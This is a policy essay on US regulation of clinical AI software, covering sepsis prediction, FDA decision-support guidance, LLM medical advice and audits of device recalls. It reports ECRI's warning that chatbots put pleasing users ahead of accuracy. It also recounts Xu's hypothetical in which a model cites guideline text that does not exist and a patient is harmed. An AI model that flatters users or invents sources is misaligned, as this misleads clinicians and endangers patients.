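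It is less clear whether a review in 2018 would have stopped the original model. The figures Epic was reporting, 0.76 to 0.83, would have met the goal of 0.75 that Prenosis had to meet. To reject the model, the FDA would have had to notice that the billing codes and antibiotic orders were inflating those figures. The FDA's 2024 special controls rightly require a "clinically justified" definition of sepsis, but reviewers wrote them after the Michigan study had made the problem widely known.

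The revised model would also be awkward to review because each of the four health systems had trained it on its own patients, so each was running a slightly different version. A single trial before sale could test Epic's method for building these models, but each hospital would still need to check its own version.

### From the 2017 draft to the 2022 guidance

The FDA's views on which programs were exempt changed a good deal over five years. The December 2017 draft focused on whether a clinician could reach the same recommendation from material open to inspection. In September 2019 the FDA replaced it with a second draft, which used a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, the group of national regulators that had defined "software as a medical device". The framework ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output matters to the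 decision. Under the 2019 draft, the FDA would not have enforced device requirements for some low-risk programs, even if they were legally devices.

The final version, issued in September 2022, dropped the framework. The FDA said it did so in response to comments, according to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*. The new text went through the four statutory criteria one by one and, by Morrison Foerster's count, gave more than thirty examples. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* concluded that various programs that had looked exempt in 2019 no longer were, and noted that the FDA had stopped mentioning its plan to leave low-risk programs alone.

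The most important changes concerned the third criterion, which covers software "supporting or providing recommendations" to a professional. The FDA now interpreted this criterion as excluding several common kinds of output.

Neither a risk score for a particular disease nor a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one qualified for the exemption. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the FDA treated both as specific diagnostic outputs, which go further than a recommendation. This is strange in some ways, because a score of 30% doesn't indicate what the doctor should do next. It is arguably less of an instruction than a list of treatments, which could be exempt.

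A program that named a single best treatment also fell outside the exemption, but one that listed several reasonable treatments for a doctor to choose from could qualify.

Software for time-critical decisions didn't qualify for the exemption either, even if it offered a list. The FDA argued that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and the fourth criterion depends on that review. The National Law Review criticized the agency for not defining "time-critical".

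The FDA narrowed its reading out of concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias can lead to errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the program gave no alert. The FDA expected both to be more likely when the program gives only one answer or the user has little time. The 1987 draft policy had required only that clinicians have an opportunity to intervene, but by 2022 the FDA wanted some reason to think they would use it.

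Under this reading, a sepsis alert like Epic's was a device for two separate reasons. It gave a risk score for a specific disease, and it called for an urgent response. Explaining the score clearly would not have exempted the alert. The guidance's examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, and alerts a clinician.

The Michigan results show why the FDA might worry about omissions, since two of every three patients with sepsis triggered no alarm. The researchers didn't measure whether nurses paid less attention to those patients because there was no alarm.

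### The objections

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, the developers' group that had lobbied for clearer rules in 2016, petitioned the FDA on February 6, 2023 to withdraw the guidance. It argued that the agency had gone beyond the statute, was trying to regulate medical practice, and would discourage people from developing useful tools (Al-Faruque 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). It also argued that other federal health agencies wanted to encourage decision support, and that Congress had the same intention when it wrote the exemption (quoted in Epstein Becker Green, *Bradley Merrill Thompson and the CDS Coalition*).

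The coalition wanted the FDA to accept that exempt software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency alone does not make a program a device. It also complained that the 2022 text contained ideas that were not in the 2019 draft, so companies had never had the chance to comment on them.

Not all of the industry agreed. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing heart algorithms, found the clarity helpful. Bayesian Health had something to gain, because a firm that is prepared to go through review is better off if its competitors have to do the same.

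The coalition wrote to FDA commissioner Robert Califf in June 2023 seeking a response, and Barbara Evans filed a second petition in July (McCarty, 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). The Senate health committee also objected in a 2024 letter.

The objection is strong for software that gives a single recommendation. Congress did not specify how many options a program must offer, and a drug-allergy alert, the clearest example of exempt software, gives only one warning. I think the objection is also fairly strong for risk scores, at least simple ones that a doctor can add up by hand. It is weaker for urgent decisions, because a nurse whose patient is deteriorating quickly may have no realistic chance to review the basis for the advice.

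If the FDA thought sepsis software was dangerous, it could also have tried using its unused power to regulate exempt programs as devices. That would have required evidence, which existed by 2022 for at least one sepsis model.

### Did the FDA enforce it?

There is little sign that the FDA enforced its new reading against hospitals or the companies that sell record systems. In March 2023 the software vendor Enzyme was still asking, in *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023), whether enforcement had started. A year later, when the FDA authorized ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using sepsis tools without FDA review. The August 2025 count of Epic's customers came almost three years after the guidance. Both versions of Epic's model had gone on sale before the FDA authorized any AI tool for sepsis.

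The FDA can put pressure on a company privately, so this does not prove that the agency did nothing, but whatever it did had not taken either version out of use. Enforcement would have been difficult because guidance is not binding, a company could have used the petitions' arguments to fight the agency's reading in court, and an order against sepsis alerts would have removed the better model along with the worse one.

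Prenosis spent nearly a year in FDA review and accepted a continuing duty to monitor its product, while larger competitors sold similar predictions to hundreds of hospitals without review or a monitoring requirement. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed some of its 2022 positions.

### The disclosure rule

The federal government could also regulate these tools through the electronic health record systems that contain them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing health data, so vendors practically need it.

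In January 2024, ONC published a rule that added requirements for "decision support interventions" (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of its certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. People called these disclosures "model cards". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main items: who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how it was validated, how well it performed, its known risks, and the plan for maintaining it. Vendors also had to have a process for managing the tool's risks.

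This rule applied whether or not a program was a device, so it avoided the argument about the four criteria. It also required much less than the FDA does. ONC set no minimum accuracy and required no new trials, so a vendor could comply by disclosing mediocre results. A hospital considering the original Epic model would still have benefited from reading that the developer had identified sepsis by billing codes, provided someone there could see why that mattered. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them locally.

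At the end of 2025, ONC proposed to remove the disclosures, along with 34 of the 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish for less regulation of AI. The first reason is weak, because vendors had been providing the information for only about a year, which is hardly enough time to find out whether it helped patients.

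ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. It was milder than the proposal overall, cutting 14 criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still dropped the model card and risk-management requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings from the whole rule, not from dropping the model cards alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention model cards.

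Most of the changes in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) take effect on December 27, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027. After that, a hospital that wants to know how its vendor tested a sepsis model will have to get that information through its contract, unless the FDA treats the model as a device.

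## 2023 to early 2026: language models reach clinicians and the FDA relaxes its test

Epic's sepsis model did one job, so people could at least argue about whether that job made it a medical device. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write from an enormous amount of text and will respond to almost any request. A doctor can use the same chat window to draft a letter to an insurer and to ask how to treat a patient's pneumonia.

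The share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, according to American Medical Association figures cited in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*. These figures cover every kind of AI, including documentation and scheduling software, so they are only upper limits on the share of doctors who ask a language model for clinical advice.

Some companies openly sell language models as clinical tools. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* describes how OpenEvidence and Perplexity promise clinicians evidence-based information to support their decisions. Most general chatbots carry a disclaimer against using them for clinical decisions, but clinicians and patients use them that way anyway. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to EMARKETER's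 *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, ECRI warned that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok sometimes give dangerous answers, and that such models tend to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy.

### A product without a single purpose

Device law starts from a product's intended use. A company selling software for finding melanoma has to mention melanoma, if only to attract buyers. Dermatologists will also ask a general chatbot about melanoma, but the company selling it never has to mention the disease. The FDA can look past a disclaimer, but a general-purpose product gives it little evidence that the company intended a medical use.

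The disclaimer is less convincing when a company offers a version made for health. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that ChatGPT Health is legally a device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care, and they want the FDA to step in. If they are right, the 2016 exemption for decision support would not help the company, since it covers only advice to health professionals. The company's best reply would probably be that it provides information, as the publisher of a medical encyclopedia does, but this becomes less convincing as the answers become more specific to one person's symptoms.

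Language models are also harder to test in premarket review because they have no fixed list of answers. IDx-DR, the eye test, could return only a few possible results, so its maker could compare each one with the verdict of expert readers. Gary Weissman, a physician and researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that a user who enters the same text ten times will get ten different outputs. He also said it is very hard to keep a model to one approved use, because it will answer questions outside that use.

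A language model can write a reason for any answer it gives, but the reason is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. This makes it harder to meet the fourth criterion of the exemption, which requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for the software's advice.

### An experiment with GPT-4 and Llama-3

Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether language models could stay within the exemption when told to. Their study, *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of a clinician who enters the facts of a case, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. They also gave the models one or more examples of answers that the FDA's 2022 guidance would have allowed from exempt software.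 They ran every combination of inputs five times because the answers varied, and counted how often the output met the FDA's description of a device.

Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, most often in emergencies. In one cardiac emergency, both recommended calling emergency services, giving aspirin and giving oxygen, and Llama-3 also suggested placing an intravenous catheter. Weissman said that a bystander could reasonably call for help and give aspirin, but that oxygen and catheters are for trained clinicians.

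The experiment is good evidence that instructions alone did not stop these two models from giving device-like answers. It does not show that the advice was bad, because the researchers classified answers by type, and some device-like answers were what a first-aid course would teach. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Under the 2022 guidance, a single recommendation for a patient who was not in danger counted as device-like, but since January 2026 the FDA has been willing to overlook some of these recommendations. It has relaxed its view of emergencies much less.

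Weissman doubted the rules as well as the models. The FDA assumed that a clinician cannot adequately review advice in an emergency, and he noted that some of the guidance's assumptions do not necessarily rest on evidence. Neither a time-critical emergency nor understanding the basis for a recommendation has a clear definition that researchers could test.

He saw several options. Developers could find better ways to keep a model within its approved use. The FDA could create a route for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one disease. He thought this would probably be easier, but doubted that anyone yet knew how to ensure safety over so wide a range. An August 2026 proposal to test generative AI the way clinicians are tested addresses the same problem. The agency could also set different rules for clinicians and bystanders, since a model that tells a stranger to start CPR may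 be useful even though current policy treats most advice to laypeople as a device function. In the meantime, he expected state governments and hospitals to have a growing opportunity to fill the gaps.

### What the FDA asked its advisers

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a new group of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024. The committee advises the agency but does not make its decisions. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024), the topics included how to evaluate a product's performance before sale, manage its risks, and monitor it afterwards. Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) concluded that the FDA might need additional controls for these products. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the committee that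 the risk of harm would increase substantially without oversight "more stringent and demanding than current requirements".

The second meeting on generative AI, on November 6, 2025, dealt with mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the products under discussion as those intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including ones that make it easier for patients to reach a professional. Committee members saw significant promise in these products but worried about how easily people accept what an AI tells them, how a company would detect a user's suicidal thoughts, and the possible effects of long-term use, according to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025).

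The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened that meeting by saying it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). This made sense for a committee that advises on medical devices, but it meant the members spent the day on products a company would bring to the FDA, while anyone in distress could already use a general chatbot.

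### UpDoc, where a doctor's protocol sets the dose

Seven weeks later, the FDA cleared a product that appears to contain a language model. UpDoc, a company in Mountain View, California, makes software of the same name for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) shows that the agency received the submission, K253281, on September 29, 2025, and cleared it on December 23, after 85 days. The database lists the product under drug dose calculators.

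According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the patient's doctor first enters a treatment plan on a web page. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about symptoms such as those of low blood sugar. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses to a phone app by voice, text or connected glucose meter. A "Conversation Service" interacts with the patient, and a separate "Clinical Service" runs alongside it in the cloud. The software computes the insulin instruction from the doctor's settings.

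Suppose a doctor has set a rule that adds two units of insulin whenever the average morning blood sugar reading over three days is above target. The patient tells the app that this morning's reading was 180, and the conversation software has to recognize that number as a blood sugar reading and store it. A fixed formula then calculates the average, applies the doctor's rule, and checks the result against the maximum dose, so the same readings always produce the same dose. The app then tells the patient the dose.

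The FDA's summary does not mention a language model. According to McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced its clearance only on June 25, 2026, and described the product as the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* assumes the announcement refers to the December clearance and compares the FDA's summary with the company's patents. In the patents, the language model conducts the conversation and picks out the facts, and a clinical algorithm makes the dosing decisions.

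This split probably made a 510(k) possible. UpDoc named the d-Nav System, an earlier insulin program, as its predicate, and the FDA found that the two had the same intended use, users and settings. The main difference it listed was which insulins each supported. If the language model had chosen the dose, the company would have had to show that a new kind of technology raised no new kind of safety question, which would have been difficult with a dose calculator as the predicate. The entry for clinical studies reads "not applicable", but the company did submit software documentation at the level the FDA expects for programs that could seriously hurt someone, and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks.

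The conversation can still cause harm, because a correct formula gives a wrong dose if the app mistakes 180 for 280. The doctor's maximum dose limits the damage, and the usability studies may have caught such errors, but the summary doesn't report how often the software misunderstands a patient. The clearance also includes a change plan that lets UpDoc add carbohydrate counting, new languages and voice commands without another submission, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic and data from each new source exactly match what a patient would have typed.

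### The guidance of January 6, 2026

Two weeks after clearing UpDoc, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support. Commissioner Marty Makary announced the new version in a video, together with looser guidance on wellness products, and said both would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The FDA had not asked for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes this large. They also note that neither document specifically deals with AI, and that the decision support guidance mentions it only as one method a maker might have used.

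The statute's four criteria stayed the same, but the FDA changed how it interprets them. The table compares the guidance texts as transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* and *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns (criterion 1) | Repeated measurements are a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device | The same, but routine vital signs taken at separate encounters are generally not a pattern |
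| Medical information (criterion 2) | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| A single recommendation (criterion 3) | Device | Still a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a disease (criterion 3) | Device | Can get the same enforcement discretion |
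| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason to distrust both single answers and urgent uses | Bears on criterion 4, through urgency and the level of automation |
| Explaining the method (criterion 4) | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The change in what counts as a pattern partly answers an old question about repeated blood pressure readings. Readings from separate visits generally do not count. Hourly heart rates and oxygen levels in a hospital record still do, and a program that analyzes them for signs of deterioration remains a device. Many hospital scores use vital signs taken every few hours, which fall between these two cases.

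The FDA left software that gives a single recommendation inside the device definition but promised not to enforce the rules against it. It could instead have decided that a single answer can be a "recommendation" under the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger find the choice puzzling because the result for developers is the same either way, but they note that the agency can withdraw its promise later. The FDA gave examples of when only one option is "clinically appropriate" but did not define the phrase.

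The FDA deleted its 2022 statement that a risk score for a specific disease is a diagnostic output. It now will not review a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will review one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also will not review a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help a patient and doctor plan. A program that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements is still subject to review.

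A company whose program looks a week ahead cannot tell from these examples whether the FDA would regulate it as a device. At a public session on March 11, 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras explained that the 24-hour program fails because the doctor has no time to consider the basis for the prediction. He added that not every program that predicts harm within 24 hours fails. So the test is how long the doctor has to think, and the number of hours is only a clue. In the guidance, the FDA still counts software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, but does not explain why such a prediction leaves too little time.

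The FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, which changes little in practice because software must meet all four to be exempt. The agency had to reissue the guidance on January 29 because its discussion of the third criterion still referred to time-critical decisions. Sepsis and stroke alarms are still on its list of devices. Deoras said, however, that the law has no explicit rule about alerts, and that one could be exempt if the clinician has enough time to review the advice behind it.

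Automation bias was the main argument for the FDA's 2022 rule on single answers. In 2026 the FDA removed that argument from the text without giving a reason, but kept the one about urgency. Doctors are unlikely to have become better at questioning a single answer in three years, so the FDA seems to have changed its judgment about how much risk to tolerate.

### What a maker has to disclose

A company that wants its program to meet the fourth criterion should, under both versions, tell the clinician:

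- what the program is for, who should use it and on which patients
- which facts it needs and how to obtain them
- in plain language, how the company developed and tested the algorithm, with enough about the data and the results for a clinician to judge whether they apply to the patients at hand
- for each patient, anything missing or unexpected in the record that could affect the advice

Gonzalez and Newberger considered the 2022 list nearly impossible to satisfy, and they expect the new wording to help companies with complex or secret algorithms. The FDA now also asks companies to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader, which is sensible because few doctors will read a long description of a training set.

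To avoid device review, software must still let doctors check the basis for its recommendations. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The company states the program's purpose and overall performance, but the FDA considers it a device because the doctor cannot see which facts it takes from the record, whether the company tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most for the patient.

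On January 7, the day after it released the new guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The document had explained how companies could show that their software's output was accurate and clinically meaningful. The decision support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still refers companies to the withdrawn document.

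### One program under both versions

A program might help hospital doctors choose an antibiotic for pneumonia by using the symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics in the patient's record. If the company discloses enough to satisfy the fourth criterion, whether the program counts as a device depends on what it shows the doctor.

| What the program does | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
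|---|---|---|
| Lists three suitable antibiotics in order of preference | Exempt | Exempt |
| Names one antibiotic, the only suitable one | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| Names one antibiotic when others would also do | Device | Device |
| Estimates the patient's risk of dying within a year | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |
| Reads the chest X-ray as well | Device | Device |

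According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), industry disliked the 2022 guidance because, critics say, it made developers "engineer artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The complaint is fair. The pneumonia company could have avoided review by listing two antibiotics it did not really recommend below the one it did, and the extra names would have done little to make the doctor think harder.

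The 2026 column has a different weakness. The line between its second and third rows depends on whether only one antibiotic is suitable, and the company makes that medical judgment itself before anyone outside has examined the program. One of the FDA's own examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic, but the agency did not name an infection or a kind of patient for which only one drug is suitable. Doctors would be unlikely to notice that the company had crossed the line unless they already knew of other good options, in which case they would not need the program much.

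Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and think the FDA has at times been too strict with low-risk software, still wonder whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety. They write that risk scores and likely diagnoses can hurt patients if nobody has properly validated them. The old rule required a company to produce that validation for the FDA, while under the new one the company is supposed to describe it to the doctor.

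### Can a language model meet the fourth criterion?

If the pneumonia company replaces its program with a language model that reads the doctor's notes and writes a paragraph recommending a drug, the product can pass the first criterion as long as it works only from text. For the second criterion, the FDA gives the example of a program that drafts a specific diagnosis from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources, which it treats as a device. A model that works from published guidelines should therefore pass, but one that draws on whatever it learned from the internet may not. The product fails the third criterion if patients also use it for advice. A model that answers freely may also fail it, because it will sometimes name one drug when several would do.

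The fourth is the hardest to meet. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, argues that language models fail it in three ways. First, a model produces its answer from a long series of probabilities for the next piece of text, which no clinician can inspect, and any explanation it adds afterwards is generated the same way. Second, the model may cite sources it invented, or a real paper that does not support the claim, which the doctor can discover only by reading the paper. Third, a confident sentence hides how uncertain the model was.

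Xu illustrates the danger with an invented 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kilograms, has poor kidney function, and needs the blood thinner apixaban. The drug's label calls for the lower dose, 2.5 milligrams twice a day, if a patient meets two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5, a sign of weak kidneys. This patient meets all three. The model copies every fact correctly from the record but wrongly classifies the patient as ineligible for the lower dose and supports the full dose with guideline text that does not exist. The doctor, who has a crowded clinic, reads and approves the explanation, and the patient has a severe hemorrhage.

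The FDA has not accepted that language models fail the criterion as a class. Asked about them at the March session, Deoras said that a program built on one "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables the clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. A good argument for his position is that the statute protects a clinician's ability to review the basis for the advice, and a doctor can do that without knowing how the software computed it. Human colleagues cannot always say what prompted their opinions either, and we judge their advice by whether the evidence supports it. In Xu's example, a doctor with the drug label open could have found the error in a minute by checking three numbers.

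This answers Xu's point about hidden probabilities better than the point about sources. A doctor can quickly check evidence that consists of three numbers and a label. When a model summarizes six studies, the doctor has to read them to check the summary, so the software saves little time. If it does save a lot of time, the doctor is probably not checking. A company can reduce the problem by restricting the model to a fixed set of guidelines and displaying the exact passage next to each recommendation. That mostly prevents invented sources, though the model can still apply a real passage to the wrong patient.

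The disclosures are also hard to make for a general-purpose model. A pediatrician needs to know whether the developers tested it on children, and Xu cites an evaluation in which a general-purpose model got about 83% of pediatric cases wrong. Newer models may do much better, but a pediatrician couldn't tell that from a disclosure describing the training data as a large part of the internet.

A company could settle some of this by planting errors in its program's advice and counting how many its intended users catch. The guidance says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, but when someone at the March session asked what kind, Deoras replied that the FDA had no specific recommendations. The agency may request such evidence if it has a question about a product. But a company that decides its language model is exempt does not have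 to register it, so the FDA may never learn enough to ask.

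## 2025 and 2026: audits of cleared devices, recalls and injury reports

The FDA publishes short summaries of the evidence for the devices it does review, along with databases of recalls and injury reports. Eric Wu and colleagues published an early audit of such records in 2021. Larger audits followed in 2025 and 2026, and they are the best available evidence of what review has achieved.

### What the summaries contain

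Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's web pages and summaries for all 903 AI devices on its list at the end of August 2024. They looked for clinical performance studies, which could include tests on scans that hospitals had already collected. The summaries reported such a study for 505 devices (56%), reported that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not address the question for the other 180 (20%).

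Only 12 of the 505 studies (2.4%) were randomized trials, in which chance decides which patients get the tool. Those 12 covered 1.3% of all 903 devices. Another 41 studies followed patients forward in time without randomizing them, 193 used existing data, and for 259 the summary did not describe the design. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. The summaries reported sensitivity for 183 devices and specificity for 176, so hospitals usually could not use them to estimate how many of a product's alarms would be false.

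These audits count only what the FDA published, and the agency's reviewers see much more. The holds that the FDA cited when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition suggest that reviewers had read the performance tests closely. An entry on the list can also be a new version of an older product, such as the 2021 update of the eye test IDx-DR. An audit that looks for a new study behind each entry could mark that update down for relying on the earlier trial, which was one of the better ones in the field. The 218 devices whose summaries state that there was no study are firmer evidence. Even for these, the makers may have done laboratory tests, which are often all that the 510(k) route requires.

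Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence of six qualities that an international guideline expects of trustworthy medical AI. For example, they counted subgroup results as evidence of fairness, and tests at several institutions as evidence that a product works in different settings. No summary had evidence for all six.

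Salih and colleagues excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and calculated most of their figures from the remaining 519, which makes their percentages look better than they should. The table gives the percentages with and without the excluded summaries.

| Evidence in the summary | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, such as repeat tests on the same patient | 58% | 27% |
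| Testing across sites, groups of patients or equipment | 34% | 16% |
| Usability, such as tests with clinicians | 26% | 12% |
| Fairness, such as results by subgroup | 25% | 12% |
| Traceability, such as logs and version records | 8% | 4% |
| Explainability, such as highlighted image regions | 3.5% | 2% |

Among the 519, the share with fairness evidence rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36% to 16%. The fall is worrying because so much of the case for these tools depends on clinicians using them properly. Salih and colleagues warn that a gap in a summary does not prove that a company skipped the work, because they did not see the confidential submissions, but doctors choosing between products cannot see those submissions either.

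### Three devices out of 1,357

The most quoted figure comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), which covered every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. The researchers used a program to collect trial registration numbers from FDA summaries, then checked the trials by hand and searched the medical literature for publications. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. The trial's main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health for 28 of these devices, and workflow for three. Only the remaining three had a trial whose main measure was something patients would feel directly, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

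The method misses many studies, because a company can run a trial without putting its registration number in the summary, and independent researchers often test a product after clearance. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 devices with prospective studies, randomized or not, on a list a third shorter, so 34 is clearly too low a count of such devices. The count of three would also exclude any trial that measured deaths as a secondary result. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted and that, without a comparison group of ordinary devices, they cannot say whether AI products are worse.

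The undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Even if the count missed nine out of every ten devices with patient-outcome trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the list. A better objection is that some of these products don't need such a trial. A program that saves technicians time by outlining organs on scans can be worth buying if it is accurate, and nobody expects it to reduce deaths. The figure matters more for programs that change what a doctor does next.

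### Recalls and missing studies

A recall is usually less drastic than it sounds. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law and would otherwise take legal action over. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. Because corrections count, a maker can "recall" a program by sending out a fix while hospitals go on using it.

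Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Makers were still investigating 23% of the recalls and attributed 42% to software design, compared with 7% of recalls across other devices cleared through 510(k). A software design problem could be a model that predicts badly or an ordinary bug that would have occurred without any AI.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and used the FDA summaries to sort the devices by whether anyone had reported testing them on patient data. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, with each pairing of a device and a recall number counted separately. Most of the recalls (109) involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of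 clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. That fits the FDA's finding from software recalls in the 1980s that most faults had been in the design from the start.

The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly, but say this needs more study.

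Another possible explanation is that listed companies are likely to sell more units to more hospitals, which gives them more chances to hear about faults, and probably have larger departments for finding and reporting them. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for sales or for whether the product was pure software or came with a machine.

The second omission mattered. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) re-examined the 903 devices in Windecker's audit, 43 of which companies had recalled. The raw figures appear to strongly support Lee.

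| Group of devices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Summary reports a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Summary states there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a reported study had about three times the recall rate of those with one. But the last two rows differ by even more, and machines have motors, cables and test kits that can fail regardless of the AI. If machines with built-in AI are also less likely to come with a clinical study, some of the threefold difference may reflect hardware faults rather than the lack of a study.

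Ren and colleagues separated the effects of more than 30 characteristics by modeling the time from authorization to recall. In their model, combining software with hardware multiplied the rate of recall by about 4.5 (interval 1.9 to 10.7). Missing information about a clinical study multiplied it by only 1.39, and the interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe missing study information as associated with recall because they required only an 80% probability that the true effect is above 1. For a typical radiology machine with no reported problems, the model estimates a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely.

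The newer work agrees with the direction of Lee's finding about validation but finds a smaller effect. It is hardly an independent check, since the two studies cover largely the same devices and use recalls from the same agency. It may also underestimate the effect, because its model adjusts for the kinds of problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to recalls through such problems, adjusting for them hides part of the effect. Ren and colleagues did not look at who owned the companies, so the evidence for a link with public ownership comes from Lee alone.

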